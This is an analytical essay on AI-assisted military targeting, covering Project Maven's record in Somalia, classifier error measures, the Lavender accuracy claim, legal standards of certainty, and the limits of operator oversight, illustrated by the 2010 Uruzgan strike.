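Target-finding software could in principle improve the part of the chain that failed in Iraq. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The two organisations had examined one of the first places where US forces used Maven.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after the computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Shabibi takes the arrival date, December 2017, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The first three rows of the table give the counts as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

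| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

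The increase in the share of harmful strikes could also be partly luck. The share rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four. This check is rough because strikes are not independent of each other, but it shows that the increase is only weak evidence of a change in risk.

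Other things changed around the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny notes that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used private contractors more. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules.

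The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. A comparison with Yemen might help, but only if US forces did not use Maven there. Parts of Yemen came under the same looser rules in March 2017, so a similar rise there would suggest that the rules were the cause.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can miss deaths, attribute another force's strike to the United States or become more thorough as a conflict attracts attention. Official figures are a weak alternative. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). A year earlier, The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International had documented 14 civilian deaths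 in just five strikes there.

Shabibi concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026, The Intercept version) that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven raised the death toll, which a reader might infer from the headline. Maven may have contributed by helping staff find more targets, which was one of its purposes, but looser rules would also have increased the number of strikes.

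### Suchman's "reinvention of accuracy"

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that militaries' claims about accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that designation correctly identifies who or what is there. Militaries then treat evidence about the weapon as evidence about the whole strike, but improvements in hitting designated points cannot reduce the uncertainty about whether the designation was right.

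Suchman's title refers to Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, about the guidance of American nuclear missiles. MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials established that a missile would land near its target, and documented uncertainties they could not remove from the tests. Nobody could test the missiles under the conditions of a nuclear war. Suchman adds a distinction from the 1980s debate over missile defence. Engineers can verify that a system meets its specification and still not know whether the specification fits the world in which the system will operate.

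She considers the second problem worse in counterterrorism, where the enemy wears no uniform, so analysts may designate someone because of their behaviour, ethnicity or associations. She also cites Lindsay, who worked on targeting for a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and later argued that the process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the area. The staff kept producing targets that suited the force's preference for raids, and learned less about the people who mattered locally.

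In a shorter essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Suchman supports the argument with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 people killed by US strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of these, 52 were high-value targets, 534 were civilians and another 190 were children. The remaining 2,565, or about 77 percent, are listed only as "other". Many of them may have been fighters whose names nobody recorded, so the figures don't show that most of the dead were wrongly chosen. But no one could calculate from these records how often targets were correctly identified, however accurate the missiles were.

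The invented example above supports Suchman's central point, since a smaller CEP left the share of hits on wrong objects at 15 percent, and Khan and Gopal's findings support it with real cases. But she goes further and argues that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" discriminatory and indiscriminate targeting. Identification is a separate step in the chain, and better sensors or software could improve it, just as better guidance makes weapons land closer to their aim points. Whether they do has to be measured, and her distinction between the two relations can't settle it in advance.

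### The case for guided over unguided weapons

Defenders of guided weapons can accept all of this and reply that the alternative is usually an unguided bomb, which can also be aimed at a misidentified target and is more likely to miss. To match one guided bomb's chance of landing within a given distance of the aim point, a force needs to drop enough unguided bombs that at least one is equally likely to land that close. That number is the square of the ratio between the two CEPs. With hypothetical CEPs of 5 metres for guided bombs and 50 metres for unguided ones, the force would need 100 unguided bombs, and on average 97 of them would land more than 10 metres from the aim point.

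Guidance also allows smaller warheads. If engineers cut the CEP from 5 metres to 3, a warhead with a lethal radius of 6 metres has the same 94 percent chance of reaching the target as one with a radius of 10 metres had before, and it endangers an area 64 percent smaller. This reduces the danger to neighbours even when planners have chosen the wrong house, but it does not protect the people inside. The first example did not show this benefit because it kept the warhead the same.

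The combat evidence for guided weapons is more about destroying targets than about sparing civilians. On the third day of the 1991 campaign, 56 F-16s attacked the nuclear research site near Baghdad with unguided bombs and failed. According to GAO, the Air Force has repeatedly cited a later F-117 mission against the site as a major success. The two missions differed in more than their bombs, because the F-16s flew in daylight against heavy defences and the F-117 was much harder for radar to detect.

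Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that GAO's 1996 summary had given the impression that guided munitions did no better than older and cheaper systems. The magazine quotes GAO as saying that the data did not validate the claims for guided munitions "without qualification". That wording is consistent with guided bombs being far more accurate than unguided ones but falling short of the advertised rates. However, GAO was assessing damage to targets, and neither Khan and Gopal nor Airwars compared guided with unguided strikes on similar targets. The case that guidance reduces civilian deaths therefore rests mainly on the geometry, which is persuasive when a force is going to attack a given target anyway.

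Guided weapons may increase the number of attacks in a campaign. Under the rule on excessive civilian harm, a commander might refuse to bomb a weapons store beside an apartment block with unguided bombs, but approve the attack with a guided one because the expected harm is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guidance cuts the average from 2 civilian deaths per strike to 0.5, and commanders then approve five times as many strikes. Ten unguided strikes would have killed 20 civilians, while the 50 guided strikes that replace them would kill 25, though they would also destroy more military targets. A government therefore could not judge from deaths per strike alone whether its new weapons had reduced total civilian deaths.

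## How often a machine's identification of a target is right

When software proposes targets, much of the danger to civilians depends on how often its identifications are right, because guidance cannot correct a wrong identification. Officials and journalists usually report this as a single percentage, such as "90 percent accurate", which refers to correct identification rather than how close a weapon lands to its aim point. That percentage could be any of several measures, and on most of them a system can score 90 percent even when most of the people it flags are civilians.

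### How engineers score a classifier

A classifier is software that sorts things into classes, such as "tank" and "not a tank". To score one, engineers run it on cases for which they already have the correct answers, and count four outcomes:

| | Really a target | Not a target |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | True positive | False positive |
| Software does not flag it | False negative, or miss | True negative |

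The usual measures are shares of these counts:

- The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless things that it flags.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged things that really are targets.
- The overall share of correct answers counts true positives and true negatives together. Engineers often call this "accuracy".

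A commander looking for missile launchers wants a high detection rate. A farmer in the search area has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is roughly the farmer's chance of being flagged. An officer reviewing one proposed target needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the target is real.

With a lower cut-off score, the machine catches more real targets but also flags more harmless people and objects.

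### How 90 percent can mean 16 percent

Suppose 1,000,000 people live in an area and 20,000 of them are fighters (all numbers here are invented). The software flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 18,000 people. The table shows what happens at two false positive rates.

| Invented example | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 98,000 |
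| Positive predictive value | 65% | 16% |
| Overall share of correct answers | 98.8% | 90% |

In the last column, the software correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians, and therefore 90 percent of the whole population. Its maker could truthfully call it 90 percent accurate, yet about five in six people on its list are civilians. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide here, because software that flagged nobody would correctly classify 98 percent of the population.

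The list fills with civilians because they outnumber fighters 49 to one. As a formula:

positive predictive value = D × S ÷ (D × S + F × (1 − S))

D is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate and S is the share of real targets in the population. For nine out of ten flagged people to be fighters in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent, or one civilian in 490.

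The same software's flags are right much more often where most of the objects it scans are hostile. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson 2026), Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven*, says that US forces expect to tolerate more error at sea than in a city. The argument put to her was that once a war has begun and merchant ships have had time to leave, everything in a box of sea is essentially enemy. If 90 percent of the vessels in the box are hostile, the software with the 10 percent false positive rate has a positive predictive value of about 99 percent. But that value depends on other civilian boats having left, and a fishing boat that stayed behind still has a one in ten chance of being flagged.

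Adding a different kind of evidence also helps. Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's computer vision, told Defense One (2025) that to distinguish combatants from non-combatants "you need to have layers". In the example with 98,000 flagged civilians, a second check with the same two rates would leave 16,200 fighters and 9,800 civilians, raising the positive predictive value from 16 to 62 percent. This result holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. A phone's location and its call records would both mislead if someone else were carrying the phone.

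### Lavender's 10 percent

The officers who described Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, said it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, according to Abraham. In a passage of the investigation that iSideWith reposted, they said the figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then authorised the system's sweeping use, by the officers' account. The army disputes that account, so the figure has no official confirmation.

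The staff drew their sample from people the system had already selected, so the 90 percent is an estimate of the positive predictive value, the most direct measure of how many wrong people are on the list. It is far higher than the 16 percent in the invented example. If it held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 of them were errors. With a sample of 300, the margin of error alone would put that number between roughly 2,500 and 5,000. The check could not show how many militants Lavender had missed, since that would have required a sample of people it had not marked.

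The estimate applies only to the list as it stood when the staff checked it. If officers later lowered the cut-off score, the people they added would have had weaker evidence against them, and a larger share of them would probably have been misidentified.

Even when the system marks the right person, the strike may hit someone else. One of the officers, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a target might have given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", who would then be bombed at home with his family. The officer said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. A check of whether the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas could have found no error in any of these cases. If the staff checked only affiliation, these deaths would come on top of the 10 percent.

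Affiliation is also a loose standard. Hamas has political and administrative branches as well as a military wing, and a clerk who supports the movement is still a civilian under the law on attacks. Abraham puts "errors" in quotation marks and reports that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. A hypothetical sample of 300 might contain 210 armed fighters, 60 people with loose ties and 30 with none. A checker would report 90 percent accuracy if any tie counted as correct, but 70 percent if only fighters did.

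### Who supplies the right answers

Engineers use answers they treat as correct, called the "ground truth", to train a classifier and then to score it. For Lavender, people had to decide who counted as a known militant in the training data and which of the system's identifications in the sample were correct.

Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) draws on Florian Jaton, who studied how engineers build ground-truth databases and found that an algorithm uses its ground truth, and to some extent reproduces it, whenever it processes new data. Suchman's example from Project Maven is a set of 150,000 images that people labelled by hand using 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck".

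Nobody can tell from the picture alone whose truck it is, so a model trained on these labels learns to pick out the trucks that the labellers thought belonged to Islamic State. If engineers test it on more images labelled by the same people, a high score means that the model agrees with the labellers, who may be wrong.

Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts check 100 people a classifier has flagged as fighters and confirm 90 of them, but one in ten of those confirmations is wrong. Only 81 of the 90 are fighters. The published accuracy figure would still be 90 percent, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

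Labels on an image can make judgements about what it shows look like facts. Suchman describes an aerial picture that Israel's lawyers presented at the International Court of Justice, with labels marking a hospital and a "terrorist" carrying a grenade launcher inside its boundary. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, concluded that the building was residential and outside the hospital grounds. People attach the same kinds of labels to the images used to train classifiers, although this picture was a court exhibit and not a classifier's output.

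Suchman argues that automated analysis reproduces and amplifies the categories in its data. This is persuasive for membership scores, because the answers used to check them are themselves intelligence assessments. It is less persuasive for tanks, because someone can later inspect the vehicle and check what it was.

### Maven's detection rates

Published accuracy figures for Maven's computer vision mostly concern objects, and they vary widely. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, relays a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong during the same early period.

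The two figures come from different places, but both could be true of the same software. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 90 rocks and shadows, its detection rate is 80 percent, but more than half of its marks are wrong. Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the early algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Operators were furious and stopped using the algorithms.

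In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came heavily from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. The algorithms also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine. The Pentagon had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and narrowed them to two dozen for use there.

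In the published comparison, people found 84 percent of the objects and software found 60 percent, but analysts can look at only part of what the sensors collect. At that rate, an analyst who has time for a tenth of the images finds about 8 percent of all the objects. Software that searches every image and finds 60 percent finds about seven times as many. It also produces false positives across all those images, and the comparison doesn't include a rate for them.

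The rate of false detections matters a great deal in wide searches. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was first used in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. In a hypothetical case where the area held 50 tanks and the software found 40, about 4 percent of its detections would be tanks. Staff would have to rule out the rest by checking them against other intelligence or looking at the images themselves.

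These figures are old, even where the book reporting them is new, and computer vision has improved since. More recent official claims are harder to assess. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which could refer to any of the measures above. In May 2025, Whitworth said that the software had cut one targeting cell's timelines from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025), but that is a claim about speed. No official detection rate or false positive rate for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

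The agency now has a formal process for checking models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has accredited two imagery models, one of them from Maven, and uses a standard "model card", which describes a model and its performance. Publishing even part of these cards would let outsiders see which measure "high accuracy" refers to.

### Why test scores don't carry over to war

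A vision model learns which patterns of pixels went with each label in its training images. It has no separate knowledge of what a tank is for or how one gets damaged. A test on similar images shows how well the model has learned those patterns, but the model's score can fall sharply on images where the patterns are different.

Terrain and weather change the background, as in the Philippines and Ukraine, and war also changes the objects themselves. Maven's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, shows a deep learning system failing to correctly identify a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they are turned to unusual angles. Buses lying on their sides are much more common in bombed streets than on ordinary roads.

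Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on a small drone boat's camera lens could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship. In Somalia, the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next.

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The detection counted as a success because the inflatable stood in for a real tank. On a battlefield, the inflatable would be a decoy and the same detection would be a false positive, and a force might waste a missile on it.

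Concealment makes test scores too high because labellers can mark only the objects they can see. If both the labeller and the software miss a camouflaged launcher, the test doesn't count a miss, since the launcher isn't in the ground truth. But software sometimes detects what people don't. Kraus reports that during a live US raid in the early days of Maven, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

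The errors most dangerous to civilians involve objects that seldom appear in the data. Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and nobody is likely to collect that many of a local type of water tanker. If one in every thousand vehicles in a test is such a tanker, and the software always mistakes it for a missile launcher, the overall score drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. The software could make this mistake far more often in a town where the water mains have been destroyed, because tankers may be on every street.

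Engineers can retrain a model when conditions change. In the spring of 2022, US staff supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite images and had companies improve the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. Performance improved, but earlier tests had not assessed the retrained model. Without retraining, a model's results tend to get worse as conditions diverge from its training data, which Manson calls "algorithmic drift".

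### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose engineers test a classifier on 300 civilians and it flags none. Its actual false positive rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, each civilian would have a 99 percent chance of not being flagged, and the chance that none of the 300 would be flagged is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Statisticians therefore say that the test rules out rates above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In the population of 1,000,000 described earlier, a rate of 1 percent put 9,800 civilians on the list.

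Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. In a test of 300 trials, a single error raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but drone images rarely are. Three hundred frames of one truck in the same light and weather amount to little more than a single trial. If the 300 images come from ten flights, and the software tends to be right or wrong about all the images from a flight, the evidence is closer to ten trials. Ten trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26 percent.

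The limit also applies only under the conditions of the test. Three thousand trials without an error in the desert do not show how often the system would be wrong in a snowy city. The article in Technology and Society argued in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors, or how to predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify something. More trials would not solve that problem unless the testers knew which conditions to include.

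### People misidentify targets too

Supporters of automated identification point out that humans already kill the wrong people. Robert Work, whose memo launched Project Maven, told a public meeting in 2021 that "the biggest contributor to inadvertent engagements is target misidentification", as Suchman quotes him. He called the idea that AI would reduce such errors an unproven hypothesis, and said there was a moral imperative to pursue it.

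In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Software that compared the shapes of helicopters might have helped, but better recognition would have addressed only part of the problem. A controller aboard the radar aircraft directing the fighters had cleared the Black Hawks into the zone, and another controller, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident, according to Technology and Society.

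The best anecdote in favour of the Maven software comes from a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. A missile can reach its target in under 40 seconds, so a system that reliably gave such warnings could save lives even if it were poor at recognising enemies.

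Kraus reports that one member of Maven's team blamed the delay in deploying AI for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That is not true as a general rule, since analysts scored 84 percent and Maven 60 in one test. The Kabul claim is harder to judge. Software might have detected people near the target, but detecting a person on video does not establish whether that person is a threat.

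Suchman objects that Work's hypothesis uses human failure to justify more automation, although the automated systems depend on the same human knowledge. This objection is a good reason to doubt that software will fix mistaken intelligence about who belongs to an armed group. It doesn't apply to software that notices a shepherd sooner, because the analyst knew what a shepherd looked like but was slow to see him.

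A fair comparison of people and machines would give both the same cases, with a realistic share of civilians, decoys and damaged vehicles. Both would need the same time and sensor data, unless the test was meant to measure the benefit of extra speed or data. The testers would have to report false positives as well as detections, since people and machines can both detect more targets by flagging more objects. They would also need correct answers from a source independent of both, such as an inspection on the ground. Technology and Society requires proof that an autonomous weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at responding to unexpected events within the rules of engagement.

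Even if a machine misidentified targets only as often as human analysts do, it could be more dangerous. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, so a second analyst may catch what the first missed. But if a model misidentifies a water tanker as a launcher, a thousand drones running that model would all make the same error.

The choice of cases can also decide the result of a test. The shepherd's video is memorable because an analyst nearly missed him, and a test of such videos would favour the software. A fair sample would also include footage in which analysts noticed everyone in good time and the software mistakenly put a box around a cloud.

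## What operators can know about a target

An error rate describes many identifications together, but an officer approving a strike has to judge the evidence for one target. That evidence usually arrives as a video feed, a file or a symbol on a map. Military rules set how certain the officer must be. They can't guarantee that the officer would notice if the evidence were wrong, and officers have killed civilians while believing they had met the standard.

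### How certain an attacker has to be

Most US strikes require positive identification, which US rules of engagement have commonly defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. The officer's belief must be one that a sensible person could hold given the information available at the time. That belief can be wrong, so an officer may meet the standard and still kill civilians.

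Near certainty is a stricter standard than positive identification. The Obama-era rules for Somalia required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The requirement about civilians matters at least as much as the higher threshold, because positive identification covers only the target. An officer can positively identify a man in a house without knowing who is in the next room. In an ordinary strike, the commander considers the risk to those people through a collateral damage estimate and may accept some deaths, which the Somalia rules almost entirely ruled out.

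In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that people, and objects such as schools and houses, are civilian. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers this rule. Taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly every attack, because some doubt almost always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt is left after the attacker has assessed the available information. Under the US law of war manual, revised on this point in 2023, attackers must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is the same presumption, but the manual doesn't specify how strong the indication has to be.

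None of these standards includes a percentage. Suppose an officer considers each of 100 proposed targets 90 percent likely to be lawful. If the officer's confidence matches the facts, ten of the attacks would hit legally protected people or objects. At 99 percent, one would. Officers could describe either level of confidence as reasonable certainty. An officer who feels 99 percent sure but is right only 80 percent of the time would also appear to meet the standard, but 20 of every 100 strikes would hit protected people or objects.

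The Pentagon leaves some details of target identification to its regional headquarters. Under a non-public targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, they should consider criteria for positive identification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Under the same doctrine, target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is an "optional process" that the commander may start once the target list exists.

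### Situational awareness

An officer who wants to be certain that someone is a fighter has to understand what is happening around that person, an understanding the military calls situational awareness. Suchman names Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, as the most frequently cited authority on it. In 1995, Endsley defined it as perceiving the things and events in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next.

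A drone operator might perceive four men loading long tubes into a pickup at night. Comprehension means working out whether the tubes are mortars or irrigation pipes, and projection means estimating where the truck will be in ten minutes and what the men will do there. Each part depends on the one before. A sharper camera mainly improves perception, and helps with comprehension only if the operator's doubt is about something visible.

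Other military writers call for much broader knowledge. Suchman quotes Brad Dostal, an Army major, who says that understanding an area includes knowing its politics, culture, economy and population as well as the military facts. Dostal was writing about what drones could contribute to this understanding, but a camera can record very little of it.

In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Suchman (2016) argues that nobody can tell civilians from fighters without situational awareness. Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and fighters in current wars often wear no uniform, so soldiers have to work out on the spot who is a civilian. Suchman considers this vagueness useful when people have the necessary competence, because no one can list in advance every situation a soldier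 will meet. But programmers have to specify unambiguously when a machine should act, so Suchman concludes that the legal distinction cannot be translated into code. The argument covers attacks on people and on inhabited buildings and vehicles, but not defences against incoming uninhabited weapons.

The claim about code looked stronger in 2016 than it does now, because a trained model needs no written definition of a civilian and language models can take some account of context. Suchman had already objected that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, while a soldier may have to respond to anything. That objection has also weakened as models accept more kinds of input. But neither a person nor a program can tell from a picture whether someone is a civilian, and fighters work hard to defeat the observer's assumptions about their behaviour.

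The same reasoning applies to people far from the battlefield. An analyst in Florida who has never visited an Afghan province, doesn't speak the language and sees it only from above may also lack what is needed to apply the rule. Suchman partly allows for this by treating autonomy as something that particular arrangements of people and technology make possible, rather than a property of either alone.

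### Inference from patterns of life

When analysts can't identify a fighter by sight, they study behaviour. In pattern-of-life analysis, they watch a person or place for days or weeks and record routines, such as who sleeps where, who visits and when the car leaves. Targeting staff may use this record to time a strike for when children are at school. They may also use it to infer who someone is, which is much riskier.

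In 2013 Letitia Long, then director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, compared this kind of work to searching an ocean for an object that might or might not be a fish, and whose importance nobody yet knows (quoted by Suchman). By then, companies had begun selling pattern-of-life software modelled on how finance and marketing predict customers' behaviour. In "signature strikes", US forces went further and attacked people without knowing their names, because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants.

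How much an observation proves depends on how common the behaviour is among fighters and among everyone else:

odds after the observation = odds before × (how often fighters do it ÷ how often civilians do it)

In a hypothetical example, one driver in 1,000 is preparing a car bomb. Analysts follow one car and make five observations, such as a stop at a certain house and the loading of heavy containers. Each is three times as common among bombers as among other drivers. If the observations are independent, together they multiply the odds that the driver is a bomber by 243. This raises the probability from 0.1 percent to about 20 percent, so about four in five drivers who behave this way are harmless.

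If the analysts wrongly believe that each behaviour is ten times as common among bombers, the same observations lead them to a 99 percent probability that the target is a bomber. If all five behaviours have one innocent explanation, such as a delivery job, together they provide little more evidence than a single observation, and the true probability is nearer 0.3 percent. The drone video is identical in all three calculations. Analysts would need to know how often ordinary residents load heavy containers into cars, which they cannot learn from a camera that follows only suspects.

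### The sceptical argument

At a hearing of a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers, according to Military Times. Time will not always solve the problem, because some evidence would look the same however long the officer studied it. That gives a sceptical argument about knowledge:

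1. An attack needs adequate grounds for believing that the target is lawful.
2. Grounds are adequate only if the operator could notice their being wrong.
3. Remote sensing and processed data often remove that ability.
4. An operator can therefore formally approve an attack without adequate grounds.

Few people would dispute the first step, since the law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The argument depends mainly on the second step. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment will believe the correct time, but would have believed the same thing an hour later. Similarly, an officer who approves an attack on a map symbol for a naval base would see the same symbol if the base had become a school. The symbol is poor evidence of what the building is today, though it is some evidence of what was there when an analyst added it to the map.

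The second step is more reasonable if it covers only the mistakes that are likely in the circumstances, such as an out-of-date record, a family in a convoy, or a school next to a barracks. Nobody can notice every possible mistake, and a careful enough enemy could build a decoy that fooled an inspector standing beside it.

The third step is a factual claim, and how far it holds depends on the equipment and the target. Suchman, drawing on the scholar Nasser Hussain, notes that drone video usually comes without sound from the ground, while the crew hears constant talk from analysts and other units. A narrow view also leaves out whatever is happening just outside the frame. Processed data can leave out more, as when a merged display shows a building's category but not the date of the photograph used to classify it or the name of the person who interpreted it. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and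 scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can substantially change its output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. But a crew with live video of a tank column in open desert keeps most of its ability to notice a mistake, so the premise needs the word "often".

#### Whether a reliable process is enough

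People often rely on things they cannot check. A driver is not considered reckless for trusting a speedometer without knowing how it works. By the same reasoning, an officer could have adequate grounds for an attack if the process that proposed the target is right often enough, even if the officer has no way to spot its errors.

This reply works well for weapons with a narrow, well-tested task, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, but it is harder to apply to attacks on buildings and people. The driver relies on the manufacturer having tested the instrument in similar cars. A targeting officer would need an error rate for this kind of target in this kind of place, and almost no such figures are public. Armed forces also learn their error rates only if they look for mistakes afterwards, and Khan and Gopal's survey suggests that the coalition in Iraq missed most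 of its own mistakes.

Even a measured accuracy rate would not show which targets are wrong. A process that is right 99 times in 100 still puts about ten wrong targets on a list of 1,000. If an officer could easily obtain a recent photograph that would expose one of those errors but relies on the average instead, the officer has not done everything feasible to verify that target.

#### Whether relying on staff is any different

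Commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify themselves. In the NATO procedure, hundreds of people may contribute to a target before anyone briefs the commander. If every approver had to be able to notice every likely mistake personally, hardly any commander would ever have had adequate grounds to attack.

This objection defeats the second step as worded, but the step holds if it instead requires that someone in the process can notice a likely mistake and raise that doubt with whoever decides. Relying on staff can meet both conditions, because a commander can ask a briefer how they know that a building is a barracks and when someone last looked, and a good briefer will volunteer that the information is old. A database entry shows its date and any doubts about it only if the designers included them. Several reviewers add very little if they all consult the same entry, as happened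 before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

#### Whether soldiers on the spot know more

Defenders of remote attack can also point out that soldiers on the scene are often in a worse position to judge a target. Soldiers under fire have seconds to decide, may see only muzzle flashes, and fear for their lives. A drone crew can watch for hours in safety, replay the video and consult a lawyer. If the soldiers have adequate grounds to attack, it seems odd to say that the crew does not.

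In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, a US squad leader on patrol, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his squad to hold fire. The men were brothers of a newly married groom and were firing in celebration, Military Times reports. Drone video would have shown two men firing a machine gun close to American soldiers, and a crew might have positively identified them as a target within moments.

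The story shows that a soldier on the scene and a remote crew get different information. The crew has more time and a wider view of the area, while the soldier can see faces, hear voices and shout a question. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats distance itself as the fault, and it helps identify the evidence that a remote operator has to replace. However, a single story chosen to open a hearing cannot show that soldiers usually judge well, and another squad might have fired.

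With these corrections, the argument applies only where nobody could notice a likely mistake, or where someone noticed one and the attack went ahead anyway. One of these happened in each of three US attacks that killed civilians, at a different point each time.

### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone began following a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, where a US special forces team was operating with Afghan soldiers. The drone's crew was in Nevada, and the analysts screening its video were in Florida. The passengers were civilians travelling together for safety. After several hours, US helicopters fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people.

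The video was ambiguous, and the crew repeatedly chose the hostile reading. The vehicles moved in a group in the dark, which suggested a military convoy. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew treated it as a sign that they were Taliban, although devout civilians pray at dawn too. When the vehicles later turned away from the American team, the people watching considered that they might be circling round to attack from the side, so by then almost any route could have seemed hostile. Intercepted radio talk suggested that insurgents were gathering nearby, which gave the team reason for fear but did not identify these vehicles.

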